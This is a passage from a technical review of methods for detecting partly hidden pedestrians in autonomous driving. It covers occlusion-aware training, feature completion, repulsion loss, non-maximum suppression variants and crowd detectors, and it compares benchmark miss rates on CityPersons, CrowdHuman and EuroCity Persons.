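VGPD also has its own version of the stricter rule for training examples. When the training program picks positive examples, it compares predictions with the visible box if a person's visible ratio is at or below a set limit, and with the full-body box otherwise. The choice of limit had a large effect on the heavy score on Caltech, which was 27.9% without the rule, 25.4% with a limit of 0.2 and 29.5% with a limit of 0.65. The limit of 0.2 slightly worsened the reasonable score, from 4.2% to 4.5%. For their main Caltech results, Huang and colleagues chose 0.4, which gave the best reasonable score (3.4%) but hardly improved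 the heavy score (27.7%). A limit of 0.2 might be a better choice when detecting hidden pedestrians matters most.

Other researchers train detectors on the head, the part that annotators find hidden least often. *Semantic Head Enhanced Pedestrian Detection in a Crowd* adds a branch that detects heads. It calculates the head labels from the body boxes, so nobody has to mark the heads by hand. *PedHunter* (2019) trains its network to predict a mask of the head. Its developers argue that this improves the features even for a pedestrian whose head is hidden. The direct benefit is greatest for someone behind a car's hood. The late crosser's head appears after the arm and leg, so a head detector has nothing to find at first.

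Researchers are still studying how to estimate what is hidden. In *Insight any invisible*, Li and Li (2026) propose what they call an occlusion perception method for crowded scenes.

### Covering people up on purpose

Training data contains few heavily occluded people, and annotators have to guess where any hidden feet are. Researchers can avoid both problems by covering part of a fully visible person in a picture. They can make as many examples as they like this way, and they know the true full-body box from the original picture. *PedHunter* includes this kind of training, which adds no computing time on the road.

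A rectangle pasted over someone's legs in a training image doesn't look like a real obstruction, because it has sharp edges, casts no shadow and doesn't stand on the road as a car does. A detector may learn to recognise people behind pasted rectangles but improve less with people behind real vehicles, so the test images must contain real occlusion.

Huang and colleagues used mix-up, which blends two training images so that each shows through the other. This forces the network to recognise people from incomplete and cluttered evidence, although it doesn't imitate a specific obstruction such as a truck or a hood. When they raised the mix-up setting from 0.15 to 0.30, the heavy score improved from 33.5% to 32.1%, while the reasonable score worsened slightly, from 8.4% to 8.6%.

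A detector should be trained on both occluded and clear examples. In *Improving Classification of Occluded Objects through Scene Context*, King, Leeds and colleagues (2025) compared training on occluded pictures, unoccluded pictures and a mixture of the two, and the mixture worked best. Their objects were groceries, so the result is only indirect evidence about pedestrians, but it agrees with what Pang and colleagues found when they included people at every level of visibility.

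### Filling in the missing features

MGAN weakens the features of the car and leaves a gap where the legs should be. Feature completion fills the gap with an estimate of the legs' features. This is meant to make a half-hidden person resemble a fully visible one, so that the second stage has less variation to handle. An earlier method, *Discriminative Feature Transformation for Occluded Pedestrian Detection*, has a similar aim. It moves the features of all pedestrians towards the average for unoccluded pedestrians that the detector classifies easily.

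*Imagine the Unseen* (2024) completes the features in two steps. The detector first locates the hidden regions by comparing the features of different proposals, which closely resemble each other only where a body is visible. A network called a generator then fills in the hidden regions. During training, a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish completed features from those of fully visible people, and the generator learns to produce features that the discriminator can't tell apart from these. Some of the training examples are people the researchers covered up artificially.

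The researchers added completion to five existing detectors, one of them a transformer, and the heavy score improved by 2.9 to 6.8 points. Gains on several detectors are more convincing than an ablation on one, because it is less likely that the method merely compensates for a defect in a particular design. Completion increased the processing time from 166 to 175 milliseconds. A car at 30 km/h travels 7.5 cm in the extra 9 milliseconds, so the added delay is small.

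Filling the hidden region with background features made the detector perform worse than leaving it unfilled. This suggests that the method could fail in traffic if the detector mislocates the hidden region and replaces accurate features with invented ones.

Completed features also contain no new information about the person in the image. The generator fills in the legs based on its training examples, whether or not there are any legs behind the hood. If it does the same for a jacket hanging in a car window, it makes a false alarm look more like a pedestrian. Frequent errors of this kind would worsen the log-average miss rate, which takes every false box into account. The improved scores suggest that this is not common in CityPersons.

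### Keeping a box on the right person

When people hide each other, the detector often detects them but draws the box in the wrong place. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2017), in *Repulsion Loss*, examined the errors of a Faster R-CNN on the "reasonable" subset of CityPersons. Of its 1,579 people, 810 were at least 10% hidden, and 479 of these overlapped with another pedestrian. The occluded people made up about 60% of all misses, and nearly 60% of the occluded people who were missed overlapped with another pedestrian. About a fifth of the false positives were boxes that had shifted towards a neighbouring person or enclosed several people.

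The ordinary training procedure assigns each proposal, or candidate box, to the annotated person it overlaps most. *Which to Match?* (2021) points out that in a crowd, two proposals with nearly the same position and features can be assigned to different people. The network then has to learn two different corrections for nearly identical input, and tends to produce a poor compromise between them.

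A loss is the number that training tries to make as small as possible. The usual loss for box positions grows with the distance between a predicted box and its target and ignores everyone else. Wang and colleagues added two terms:

loss = attraction + α × repulsion from other people + β × repulsion from other boxes

The attraction term is the usual distance between the predicted box and the target. The next term penalises the predicted box for overlapping a neighbour. To calculate it, the training program finds the annotated person, other than the target, with whom the proposal overlaps most. It then divides the area that the predicted box shares with that neighbour's box by the area of the neighbour's box. If this fraction is x, the penalty is −ln(1 − x) in the version that worked best.

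For example, two pedestrians might stand side by side, each with a box 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, with the boxes' left edges 28 pixels apart. A perfect box around the left pedestrian covers 12 of the neighbour's 40 pixels of width, so x is 0.3 and the penalty is 0.36. If the box slips 12 pixels to the right, x rises to 0.6 and the penalty to 0.92. The ordinary loss would also penalise the slipped box, but the extra term makes the total loss higher for an error towards the neighbour than for an equal error away from it.

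The penalty divides the overlap by the area of the neighbour's box because that area is fixed, so the network can lower the penalty only by reducing the overlap. With IoU, the network could also lower it by drawing a larger box, because that increases the total area covered.

The last term applies to pairs of predicted boxes that belong to different people. In its best version, it is the average IoU of those pairs. It keeps the boxes apart, so the detector is less likely to delete one of them as a duplicate.

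On heavily occluded people, repulsion from other people improved the score by 3.1 points, repulsion from other boxes by 1.5, and both together by 3.7. The extra terms add computation only during training, but the improvement depends on their weights. With α and β both at 0.5, the reasonable score improved from 14.6% to 13.2%, but with α at 0.7 and β at 0.3 it improved only to 14.1%. In the example, even the perfect box has a penalty of 0.36, which would fall if the box moved away from the person it is supposed to enclose. This suggests that the weights matter because too much repulsion pushes good boxes out of place.

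Zhang, Wen and colleagues say this balance is hard to control, and they use attraction alone. Their aggregation loss also requires the average position of all the proposals for one person to be close to that person's box, which keeps the proposals in a tight group. The loss improved results by 1.9 points on its own and by 3.2 when combined with part pooling.

Repulsion loss does not help when an object hides the person. The pedestrian behind the hood and the late crosser have no other pedestrian nearby for their predicted boxes to shift towards, so both extra loss terms are zero or close to it.

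### Using the surroundings

A detector can also use a person's surroundings as evidence. A head directly above a car's hood, at the right height for someone standing on the street behind the car, is more likely to be a pedestrian than the same shape on a billboard. Ordinary convolutional networks process mostly local patterns, so recent detectors add components that combine information from distant parts of the image.

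Zheng, Ji and colleagues add two such components in sequence. An attention module first gives more weight to useful features and positions and less to background noise. A Mamba module then carries information across the whole feature map in both directions, so that the features at the hood can reflect the head above and the street around it. On heavily occluded people, the attention module alone gained 3.8 points and the Mamba module alone gained 4.0, but together they gained only 4.2, evidently because they correct many of the same errors. A better way of merging coarse and fine feature maps brought the full gain to 4.4 points. When the Mamba module came first, noise spread through the whole map before the attention module could suppress it, and the results were worse.

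Transformers achieve a similar effect with self-attention, in which every position in the image draws directly on every other. When Zheng, Ji and colleagues used self-attention in place of Mamba, they gained nearly as much, 3.9 points, but needed about 3.6 times the memory. Another difficulty with complete transformer detectors is that they produce a fixed number of predictions, which the designers have to set to suit the density of the crowd.

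In standard training, a transformer detector also matches only one prediction to each person and treats other, nearly identical predictions as wrong. MTOM, a 2024 detector, allows several predictions to match the same person. Huang and colleagues list its score for heavily occluded pedestrians on CityPersons as 27.1%, well ahead of the 32.0% for their own VGPD (lower is better).

VLPD, a detector from 2023, gets context from a vision-language model, which has learned from captioned pictures to match images with words. Without any human labelling, this model can mark the areas of a street scene that are likely to be road, building, car or person. The detector learns to reproduce these areas and to keep the features of pedestrians distinct from everything else. *Imagine the Unseen* gives VLPD's heavy score as 34.9%, which reflects the whole detector and not the language component alone. Zheng,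 Ji and colleagues report that VLPD did slightly better than their own network on the less occluded people in Caltech but 4.1 points worse on the heavily occluded. They attribute its strength to more careful treatment of objects that resemble people. Recognising objects such as lamp posts probably does more to prevent false alarms than to help detect a person when only an arm is visible.

Context can also mislead a detector, as in the grocery experiments of King, Leeds and colleagues. One of their methods multiplies the detector's score for each product by the frequency of that product in the type of scene shown. Their data contain no cans of chowder in refrigerators, so the frequency is zero and the program can never report one there, however clear the picture. This method raised the share of objects found only from 70.3% to 71.0%, while using a separate network for each type of scene raised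 it to 85.5%.

Few training images show a person running into an open lane when traffic has a green light. A detector that relies heavily on context may therefore give that person a lower score than a pedestrian on a sidewalk with the same body parts visible. A developer could test this by pasting the same partly hidden person into both scenes and comparing the scores.

### Smaller gains on newer detectors

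The ablations start from very different detectors. All scores in the table are log-average miss rates on the heavy subset of CityPersons. Zhou and Yuan, like Pang and colleagues, leave out people with a visible ratio below 0.2, which makes their subsets easier.

| Source | What the researchers added | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Repulsion loss | 60.6% | 56.9% |
| Zhang, Wen and colleagues | Part pooling | 54.5% | 53.0% |
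| Zhou and Yuan | Second box and stricter choice of examples | 48.9% | 44.9% |
| Pang and colleagues | Visibility mask and extra penalty | 57.0% | 51.7% |
| Zheng, Ji and colleagues | Attention, Mamba and improved merging | 48.1% | 43.7% |
| Huang and colleagues | Auxiliary visible-box layers | 35.4% | 33.8% |
| Huang and colleagues | Repulsion loss, added to the row above | 33.8% | 33.5% |

Repulsion loss improved a 2017 detector by 3.7 points and a 2025 detector by 0.3. The newer detector already had the auxiliary layers, which also reduce duplicate boxes, so there may have been less left to correct. The 0.3-point gain could also easily be chance, because Huang and colleagues report only one score for each variant. Repulsion loss did improve their reasonable score from 9.1% to 8.4%, so it was still worth including.

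General design choices can matter as much as the remedies for occlusion. Before adding the auxiliary layers, Huang and colleagues changed how their detector merged feature maps. This helped with small pedestrians but worsened the heavy score from 33.2% to 35.4%, and the auxiliary layers recovered only 1.6 of those 2.2 points. A developer who adopts one of these remedies because of its published gain should therefore repeat the ablation on the detector the car will use.

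## Separating people who overlap in a crowd

A detector can find two overlapping people and still report only one. Most detectors draw several boxes around each person, so a clean-up step called non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps one box and deletes any others that overlap it heavily. This step assumes that the overlapping boxes show the same person, but in a crowd they often show different people.

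Overlap is a particular problem at crossings, because people there walk across the car's view. Two friends walking side by side are at slightly different distances from the car but in nearly the same place in the image. In *Detection in Crowded Scenes*, Chu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) counted 1,579 people in the "reasonable" CityPersons validation images, 108 of whom had boxes with an IoU above 0.5 with somebody else's. An ordinary detector with NMS found 59% of these 108 people and 93% of the rest. In CrowdHuman, where the crowds are much denser, 21% of people overlap this much.

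### How NMS deletes a correct box

Bodla, Singh and colleagues (2017), in *Soft-NMS*, set out the standard procedure:

1. Collect all the boxes and their confidence scores.
2. Move the box with the highest score to the list of final detections.
3. Calculate the IoU of that box with every remaining box, and delete any whose IoU is above a fixed NMS threshold, often 0.5.
4. Go back to step 2 until no boxes remain.

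Suppose the detector draws box A around the nearer of two pedestrians, with a score of 0.9, and box B around the farther one, with a score of 0.8. Both boxes are 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and B is 10 pixels to the right of A, so their intersection over union (IoU) is 0.6. With an IoU threshold of 0.5, non-maximum suppression (NMS) keeps A, which has the higher score, and deletes B. At that threshold, NMS deletes the lower-scoring of two equal-sized boxes whenever their horizontal offset is less than a third of their width. That is 13 pixels here, or about 23 cm for someone 1.75 m tall.

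Raising the threshold to 0.7 keeps B but causes the opposite error. The detector has probably drawn other boxes around the nearer friend too. Say one of them, C, has a score of 0.6 and sits 10 pixels to the left of A. Its IoU with A is 0.6, the same as B's, so it is kept too. The car now receives three boxes for two people, up from one at the lower threshold. No threshold can keep B and remove C, because both overlap A by the same amount.

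Chu and colleagues measured this trade-off on CrowdHuman. The log-average miss rate was lowest at a threshold of 0.5 (42.9%). It rose to 48.5% at 0.3, where NMS deletes more boxes around real people, and to 68.5% at 0.8, where it leaves more duplicates. Average precision (AP), which combines the share of people found with the share of boxes that are correct, was best at 0.6.

Better training can't stop non-maximum suppression (NMS) from deleting correct boxes when people overlap. *NMS by Representative Region* (Huang, Ge and colleagues, 2020) considers a perfect detector that draws one exact box around each of the 99,481 people in the CrowdHuman validation images. NMS with a threshold of 0.5 still deletes nearly 10% of those boxes. *What Makes for End-to-End Object Detection?* (2020) reports a 5% loss, and the difference is probably due to a different threshold.

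The problem should be much smaller for lidar detectors that draw boxes on a map of the ground, since two people can't stand in the same spot. In *Coordinate Frame Recovery, Per Class NMS and Null Return Modelling*, Upganlawar (2026) nevertheless blames NMS for deleting neighbouring pedestrians from a roadside lidar's detections. Raising the threshold for pedestrians from 0.3 to 0.7 increased the average score across all object types from 0.075 to 0.430. But when Upganlawar later put the threshold back to 0.3, the pedestrian score fell by only 0.003. The second result is easier to believe, because two square boxes 0.7 m wide, side by side, reach an IoU of 0.3 only if their centres are less than 38 cm apart, which is close even for a crowd.

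### Changing the rule for deleting boxes

Soft-NMS, proposed by Bodla and colleagues, lowers the score of an overlapping box instead of deleting it. The linear version multiplies a box's score by 1 − IoU if its IoU is at or above the NMS threshold. B therefore falls from 0.8 to 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and C from 0.6 to 0.24. A smoother version multiplies the score by exp(−IoU²/σ), which leaves B at 0.39 if σ is 0.5.

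Whether the car detects the second friend now depends on the confidence threshold. At 0.3, the linear version correctly keeps A and B and drops C. But Chu and colleagues got the best balance of people found and false boxes at thresholds of 0.6 on CityPersons and 0.7 on CrowdHuman. At those thresholds, Soft-NMS found exactly as many people as ordinary NMS. Its improvement in AP comes from low-scoring boxes that a car would probably discard.

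Another approach is to raise the NMS threshold only where the image is crowded. In *Density-based Object Detection in Crowded Scenes* (2025), the network estimates local crowding on a scale from 0 to 1, and the threshold rises in proportion from 0.5 to 0.8. If the estimate around the two friends is 0.5, the threshold is 0.65 and B survives, but unfortunately so does C. *Attribute-aware Pedestrian Detection in a Crowd* (2019) raises the same objection to Adaptive-NMS, an earlier version of the idea.

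Adaptive-NMS had a lower miss rate on CrowdHuman in its original paper, but in *FeatureNMS* (2020) it did slightly worse than ordinary NMS, even when given the true crowd density instead of an estimate. Adaptive-NMS doesn't use the neighbour's position. *NOH-NMS* (2020) takes nearby people into account during suppression, and the second friend's position on the right would be enough information to keep B and delete C.

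Huang and colleagues get a similar result by comparing only the visible parts of people. Their detector predicts a full-body box and a visible box for each person, and NMS uses the IoU of the visible boxes. In one of their pictures, two people's full-body boxes have an IoU of 0.63, but their visible boxes have an IoU of only 0.18. In the example, the nearer friend hides all of the farther one except a strip 10 pixels wide. That strip doesn't overlap the nearer friend's visible box, so NMS keeps B. A and C show the same person, so their visible boxes should still mostly overlap, and NMS deletes C.

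The new rule works only if the visible boxes are good. With a simpler version of the detector, it raised the log-average miss rate on CrowdHuman from 45.3% to 45.9%. It lowered the rate only after the researchers improved the features the detector uses to predict both boxes.

### Two people from one proposal

An ordinary two-stage detector predicts one person from each proposal, a region of the image that may contain someone. When two people overlap heavily, a proposal that covers one nearly always covers the other, so the detector has to get different people from nearly identical proposals. Chu and colleagues' detector, CrowdDet, avoids this by predicting both people from each such proposal.

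During training, the two predictions have no fixed order. The training program calculates the loss for both possible pairings with the annotated people and uses the smaller:

loss = min(first prediction ↔ A and second ↔ B, first prediction ↔ B and second ↔ A)

If a proposal covers only one person, the other prediction should be "background". Chu and colleagues also change NMS so that a box can't delete another box from the same proposal. A and B come from the same proposal, so both survive, but A still deletes C, which comes from a different one.

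Neither change helps much without the other. Predicting two people per proposal raised AP on CrowdHuman from 85.8% to 87.4%, and adding the exception raised it to 90.3%. An optional second round of predictions, meant to remove false boxes, raised it to 90.7%.

This method can still miss someone when three people overlap. Each proposal makes only two predictions, so the third person has to come from another proposal, and NMS may delete that box. Such cases seem to be rare. *CrowdQuery* (Dähling, Krebs and Zöllner, 2025) reports an average of 0.02 overlapping groups of three per image in STCrowd, a dataset of crowded scenes, even at an IoU threshold of only 0.3.

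The table compares each method with the same detector using ordinary NMS. The CityPersons scores are for the reasonable subset.

| Source | Method | CrowdHuman AP | CrowdHuman miss rate | CityPersons miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | Soft-NMS | 85.8% → 88.2% | 42.9% → 42.9% | 11.7% → 11.8% |
| Chu and colleagues | Adaptive-NMS (its developers' figures) | 83.1% → 84.7% | 52.4% → 49.7% | – |
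| Huang and colleagues | NMS on visible boxes | 85.6% → 89.3% | 44.2% → 43.4% | 12.3% → 11.1% |
| Chu and colleagues | CrowdDet | 85.8% → 90.7% | 42.9% → 41.4% | 11.7% → 10.7% |

The one-point gain on CityPersons understates CrowdDet's improvement on overlapping people, because only 7% of the people in that subset overlap heavily with someone else. Of those 108 people, CrowdDet found 96 and the ordinary detector found 64. CrowdDet also found slightly more of the others. These counts use a fixed confidence threshold, so they are closer than the average score to how a detector would perform in a car.

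### Detectors that need no NMS

Some detectors produce a set of people directly, without an overlap rule. *End-to-end people detection in crowded scenes* (Stewart and Andriluka, 2015) uses a recurrent network that outputs one person after another. DETR, a transformer detector from 2020, outputs the whole set at once from "queries", each of which can become one box. Because training matches only one box to each person, the network has to learn to give duplicates low scores. In the example, A and B can both have high scores whatever their IoU, while C should have a score near zero.

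One-to-one training worked badly for crowds at first. *End-to-End Object Detection with Fully Convolutional Network* (2020) reports an AP of 72.8% on CrowdHuman for the original DETR, compared with 86.1% for FCOS, an ordinary detector with NMS. The problem was apparently DETR rather than the training rule, since a convolutional detector with one-to-one training reached 89.1% and found 96.5% of the people. That is more than the 95.1% that remained when the researchers applied their NMS to the annotations themselves.

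Transformers have since overtaken CrowdDet on CrowdHuman. Dähling and colleagues, from Mercedes-Benz and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, estimate a map of how densely people fill the image and feed it to the queries of a transformer called DDQ. They reached an AP of 94.0% and a miss rate of 39.0%, against 90.7% and 41.4% for CrowdDet. DDQ still uses a form of NMS inside the network to thin out the queries. On STCrowd, CrowdDet still had the lower miss rate, 30.7% against 31.4%, despite a lower AP.

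Transformers also still produce duplicate detections. In *Order Matters*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026) added NMS back to two of them, which changed AP on CrowdHuman by between −0.3 and +0.2 points, depending on the threshold. Their own method sorts the queries so that each strong candidate comes just before its closest competing candidates. A recurrent network, trained to lower the scores of those competing candidates, then processes the list in order. This raised AP by 1.1 points on one detector and 0.8 on the other.

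In *Match One, Learn with Graph*, Fan, Fu and colleagues (2026) let related queries exchange information, which raised AP on CrowdHuman from 57.5% to 58.9%. These numbers are far below 94.0% because they are averages over increasingly strict IoU thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.95. At the usual threshold of 0.5, AP fell from 87.6% to 87.2%. So the method places boxes more accurately, but these results don't show that it finds more of the people in a crowd.

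### Lowering the score of a badly placed box

NMS always keeps the box with the highest score, even if that box is badly placed. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *DensePed-Lite* that when a person is partly hidden, a high score no longer indicates an accurate position. A detector calculates the score and the position in separate branches. If only a head shows above the crowd, the head may be enough for a high "person" score, while the position of the feet is little more than a guess. NMS then keeps the badly placed box and may use it to delete a better box for the same person, or a neighbour's box.

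Their detector estimates this uncertainty from its own output. For each edge of a box, the position branch produces probabilities for a row of possible positions. Suppose it gives 60% to one position and 40% to the next one along. The variance is 0.6 × 0.4 × 1² = 0.24. If the 40% belongs to a position four steps away, the variance is 0.6 × 0.4 × 4² = 3.84. An earlier method used only the highest probabilities, which are 60% and 40% in both cases, so it missed the difference. DensePed-Lite subtracts the variance:

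final score = σ(c + t − λ × variance)

Here c is the raw "person" score, t is a learned term based on the highest probabilities, λ is a learned weight, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. With t = 0 and λ = 0.5, the score of a badly placed box with c = 2.2 and a variance of 3.84 drops from 0.90 to 0.57. The score of a well-placed box with c = 1.4 and a variance of 0.24 drops only from 0.80 to 0.78, so NMS now keeps the well-placed box.

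The penalty could push a real pedestrian below the confidence threshold, because someone whose legs are hidden will usually have an uncertain lower edge. Overall, though, the new scoring alone raised recall, the share of people found, from 0.513 to 0.525 on CityPersons, and it also raised the share of boxes that were correct. Wang and colleagues don't break recall down by visibility, so recall for the most heavily hidden people may have risen less than the average, or even fallen.

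DensePed-Lite has two further components. One scans the image features along two different paths and learns how much weight to give each, and the other checks that coarse and fine features agree before merging them. The complete detector reached a recall of 0.529 on CityPersons and 0.713 on CrowdHuman, where the original detector, YOLOv11n, had 0.678. Wang and colleagues say the three parts reinforce one another, but the evidence for this is weak. On CityPersons, adding either component alone to the new scoring lowered recall, to 0.519 and 0.518, and adding both raised it by only 0.004, which could be chance.

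A recall of 0.529 means the detector misses nearly half the annotated people, which would be alarming in a car. DensePed-Lite is deliberately small, with 2.53 million parameters, and works on 640 × 640 pixel images. CityPersons images are 2,048 pixels wide, so they shrink by a factor of 3.2. The two friends become 31 pixels tall, and the visible strip of the farther one is about 3 pixels wide. In the same comparison, a Faster R-CNN with 41.3 million parameters reached only 0.514, which suggests a bigger network doesn't help much at this image size. The scoring method might well be useful in a larger detector with sharper images, but nobody has shown that yet.

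### When the car needs separate boxes

For braking, one box is often enough. If the two friends are in the car's lane, the car has to stop whether it detects one of them or both. An extra box such as C does little harm, because it is next to a real person. False detections can cause unnecessary emergency braking, as Dähling and colleagues warn, but mainly when nobody is near the box. This is a reason to set the NMS threshold in a car somewhat higher than the value that gives the best benchmark score.

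Merging two people into one box does, however, make it harder to predict what they will do next. For example, a person at the back of a group waiting at the curb might step out. If NMS has merged that person with a neighbour, the car has no track for them and no record of their speed. Merging can also create false movement. If A has the higher score in one frame and B in the next, the surviving box jumps by 10 pixels, or about 17 cm. At ten frames per second, that looks like a speed of 1.75 m/s, faster than most people walk. A tracker will smooth out some of this false movement.

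The late crosser runs alone, so NMS cannot delete their box as a duplicate of a neighbour's. But suppose a companion is running alongside, hidden from the car behind the late crosser. One box for the pair is enough to start braking. If the companion then stops in the lane while the late crosser runs on at 3 m/s, their boxes are 23 cm apart within a tenth of a second, and NMS no longer deletes the second one. NMS adds a delay of about one frame, but the tracker then needs several more to estimate the companion's speed. Meanwhile, the car must not speed up just because the person it was tracking has left the lane.

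People who stay mostly hidden are harder to recover. *GateTrace* (2026) examined how tracking systems register individual crossings in dense crowds. The main system registered only 114 or 115 of 180 crossings by people with low visibility, depending on how the researchers counted. Removing several later checks raised this to at most 128. In 43 of the missed crossings, the tracker either had no box linked to the person at the right moment or had boxes that never showed a possible crossing.

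## Benchmark results and the pedestrians detectors still miss

On CityPersons, recent detectors have log-average miss rates of about 8% on the "reasonable" subset and about 32% on the "heavy" subset, which correspond very roughly to missing one person in twelve and one in three. The heavy scores need careful reading because some comparisons mix results for different definitions of "heavy" in one column.

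### Two meanings of "heavy"

An overview by Feifel and colleagues, which ends in 2022, appears to show fast progress on occlusion. Between CSP (2019) and F2DNet (2022), the score falls from 11.0% to 8.7% on the "reasonable" subset and from 49.3% to 32.6% on the "heavy" subset. The stated range for "heavy" is a visible ratio from 0 to 0.65.

F2DNet's 32.6% almost certainly belongs to a different range. *Localized Semantic Feature Mixers for Efficient Pedestrian Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Khan, Nawaz and Dengel, 2023) lists the same figure and defines "heavy" as 0.2 to 0.65, and Khan was also the lead author of the F2DNet paper. *VLPD* (2023) gives CSP's score as 49.3% on the wider range and 40.6% on the narrower. On the narrower range, F2DNet therefore improves on CSP by 8.0 points, not 16.7. Khan and colleagues' table also mixes the two ranges, since it lists CSP at 49.3%.

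*VLPD* reports scores on both ranges for six detectors, and *Selecting Learnable Training Samples is All DETRs Need in Crowded Pedestrian Detection* (2023) does so for a seventh, the transformer detector Iter-D-DETR. Leaving out people who are less than 20% visible lowers the heavy-occlusion scores of these seven by 7 to 10 points, a larger drop than most remedies for occlusion achieve.

The table separates the two ranges. The scores for repulsion loss, CSP and VLPD come from the *VLPD* paper, and those for F2DNet and LSFM come from Khan and colleagues, who developed LSFM. The scores for MTOM and VGPD come from Huang and colleagues, who developed VGPD. The CLASP results come from *CLIP-Guided Adaptable Self-Supervised Learning for Human-Centric Visual Tasks* (2026).

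| Detector | Year | Reasonable | Heavy, 0 to 0.65 | Heavy, 0.2 to 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repulsion loss | 2017 | 13.2% | 56.9% | – |
| CSP | 2019 | 11.0% | 49.3% | 40.6% |
| Iter-D-DETR | 2022 | 10.4% | 40.8% | 32.2% |
| F2DNet | 2022 | 8.7% | – | 32.6% |
| VLPD | 2023 | 9.4% | 43.1% | 34.9% |
| LSFM | 2023 | 8.5% | – | 31.9% |
| LSFM, with extra training data | 2023 | 6.7% | – | 23.5% |
| MTOM | 2024 | 8.3% | – | 27.1% (range uncertain) |
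| VGPD | 2025 | 7.7% | – | 32.0% (probable range) |
| CLASP | 2026 | 9.2% | 37.4% (probable range) | – |

VGPD probably belongs in the narrower column because Huang and colleagues follow the Caltech subsets, which start at 0.2. CLASP replaces the part of CSP that extracts image features with a network trained beforehand on a large collection of pictures of people. Its developers compare the result with CSP's 49.3%, which suggests that they used the wider range and that the gain is 11.9 points. If they used the narrower range, the gain is only 3.2 points. DensePed-Lite, also from 2026, has no row because Wang and colleagues report recall and precision instead of a miss rate.

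From CSP to VGPD, the reasonable score fell by 30%, while the heavy score, measured on the narrower range, fell by about 21%. Detection of heavily hidden people has therefore improved more slowly than detection of visible people, although the mixed column suggests the opposite. MTOM may be an exception, because its heavy score is a third below CSP's.

### What a heavy score means on the road

The late crosser is heavily occluded only very briefly. A full-body box for someone 1.75 m tall is about 0.72 m wide, and the runner moves at 3 m/s, so the visible ratio climbs from 0 to 0.65 in about 0.16 seconds. A camera taking ten images per second captures one or two frames in that time. If the detector misses the runner in those frames but succeeds in the next, the car loses a fraction of a second.

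The pedestrian behind the parked car's hood has a visible ratio of 0.35 for as long as they stand there. If the detector misses them in one frame, it is likely to miss them in the next, because the picture has hardly changed. The heavy score is much more informative about how well the detector finds this person than about how well it finds the runner.

Processing time can matter as much as a few points of miss rate. Huang and colleagues list 0.73 seconds per CityPersons image for Pedestron, a 2021 detector, and 0.10 seconds for VGPD. A car at 30 km/h travels 6.1 m while Pedestron processes an image and 0.8 m while VGPD does. Khan and colleagues measured their times on a GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card from 2017, so a computer built for a robotaxi should be faster. But a designer still has to check whether an accurate detector is fast enough for the car to act on its results.

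### EuroCity Persons

Heavy scores are lower on EuroCity Persons. Khan and colleagues trained and tested only on the daytime scenes:

| Detector | Reasonable | Heavy, 0.2 to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 8.5% | 37.0% |
| Faster R-CNN | 7.3% | 52.0% |
| Pedestron | 6.6% | 33.3% |
| F2DNet | 6.1% | 28.2% |
| LSFM | 4.7% | 23.8% |

The amount of training data probably explains much of the difference. EuroCity's daytime training set has 21,795 images, against 2,975 for CityPersons. When Khan and colleagues trained an unchanged LSFM on two other traffic datasets before CityPersons, its heavy score there dropped from 31.9% to 23.5%, almost the same as on EuroCity.

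The 52.0% for Faster R-CNN looks doubtful. On EuroCity's test images, whose labels the organisers keep secret, the same type of detector scores 38.1%, slightly better than YOLOv3's 40.1% (lower is better). The two Faster R-CNN scores may come from versions that were trained differently. A 14-point gap between scores for nominally the same detector is a good reason not to choose a detector from a published table alone.

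### Hidden legs

*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) examines which hidden body parts affect detection most. The researchers ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in the EuroCity dataset, all taller than 60 pixels. Annotators had marked 17 joints on each person and noted which were hidden. For each joint, the researchers compared the miss rate when it was hidden with the rate when it was visible.

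At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the eight detectors missed 22.5% of people on average. A hidden ankle or knee raised the miss rate by about 23 percentage points and a hidden hip by about 18. A hidden elbow or shoulder added about 13 points, a hidden wrist 11, and a hidden eye, ear or nose between 4 and 6.

The average joint was hidden in 39.3% of people. If ankles were hidden equally often, the 23-point gap corresponds to miss rates of about 14% for people with a visible ankle and 36% for those with a hidden one, which is more than two and a half times as high.

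With so many pedestrians, even a trivial difference is statistically significant, so the researchers also calculated Cohen's h, a measure of effect size that doesn't grow with the sample:

h = 2 × (arcsin √p₁ − arcsin √p₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates. For miss rates of 0.36 and 0.14, h is 0.52, close to the average of about 0.55 that Khoshkdahan and colleagues report for ankles. By the usual convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The two general-purpose detectors, YOLOv12-S and YOLOv12-X, had values just above 0.8.

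A car's hood hides exactly these joints, whereas the late crosser's leading leg comes into view early.

The small effect of hidden eyes doesn't show that a detector copes well when a van covers someone's head. Khoshkdahan and colleagues count a joint as hidden if the person's own body covers it, so the eyes of everyone who faces away from the camera count as hidden, even though those people are otherwise in plain view. The effects for different joints also can't be added together, because the joints aren't independent. Whatever hides a person's knees usually stands on the road and hides the ankles too.

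Part of the leg effect may also come from scoring detections against full-body boxes. The general YOLO detectors were trained on COCO, a collection of everyday pictures. Its boxes usually cover only the visible part of an object, so an accurate box around a head and torso may count as a miss. This would explain why additional training on CityPersons, which uses full-body boxes, reduced YOLOv12-S's ankle gap from 32.7 to 20.9 points even though its overall miss rate at that threshold rose from 19.8% to 22.9%.

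### Standing still and crossing side-on

Khoshkdahan and colleagues also sorted people by posture. They called a stance "aligned" if the legs were close together and both knees were bent by no more than 12°. People in that stance are usually standing still. The detectors missed about 27% of them, compared with about 20% of people with bent or separated legs, a difference of 6.8 percentage points.

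The miss rate for people seen from the side was 3.0 percentage points higher than for people facing the car and 6.3 points higher than for people facing away. Based on each group's share of the data, the rates are roughly 26% from the side, 23% from the front and 19% from behind. This is a problem because most people crossing in front of a car are side-on to it. The miss rate was also 4.9 points higher for people with straight elbows than for people with an arm bent to hold a phone or a bag.

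These effects (h between 0.07 and 0.16) are much smaller than the effect of hidden legs. Distance alone doesn't explain them, because when the researchers repeated the analysis on people more than 110 pixels tall, every difference kept its direction, and the gaps between the side view and the others widened slightly. But they examined one attribute at a time, so occlusion could still explain part of the stance effect. People waiting at a curb often stand in groups or behind parked cars.

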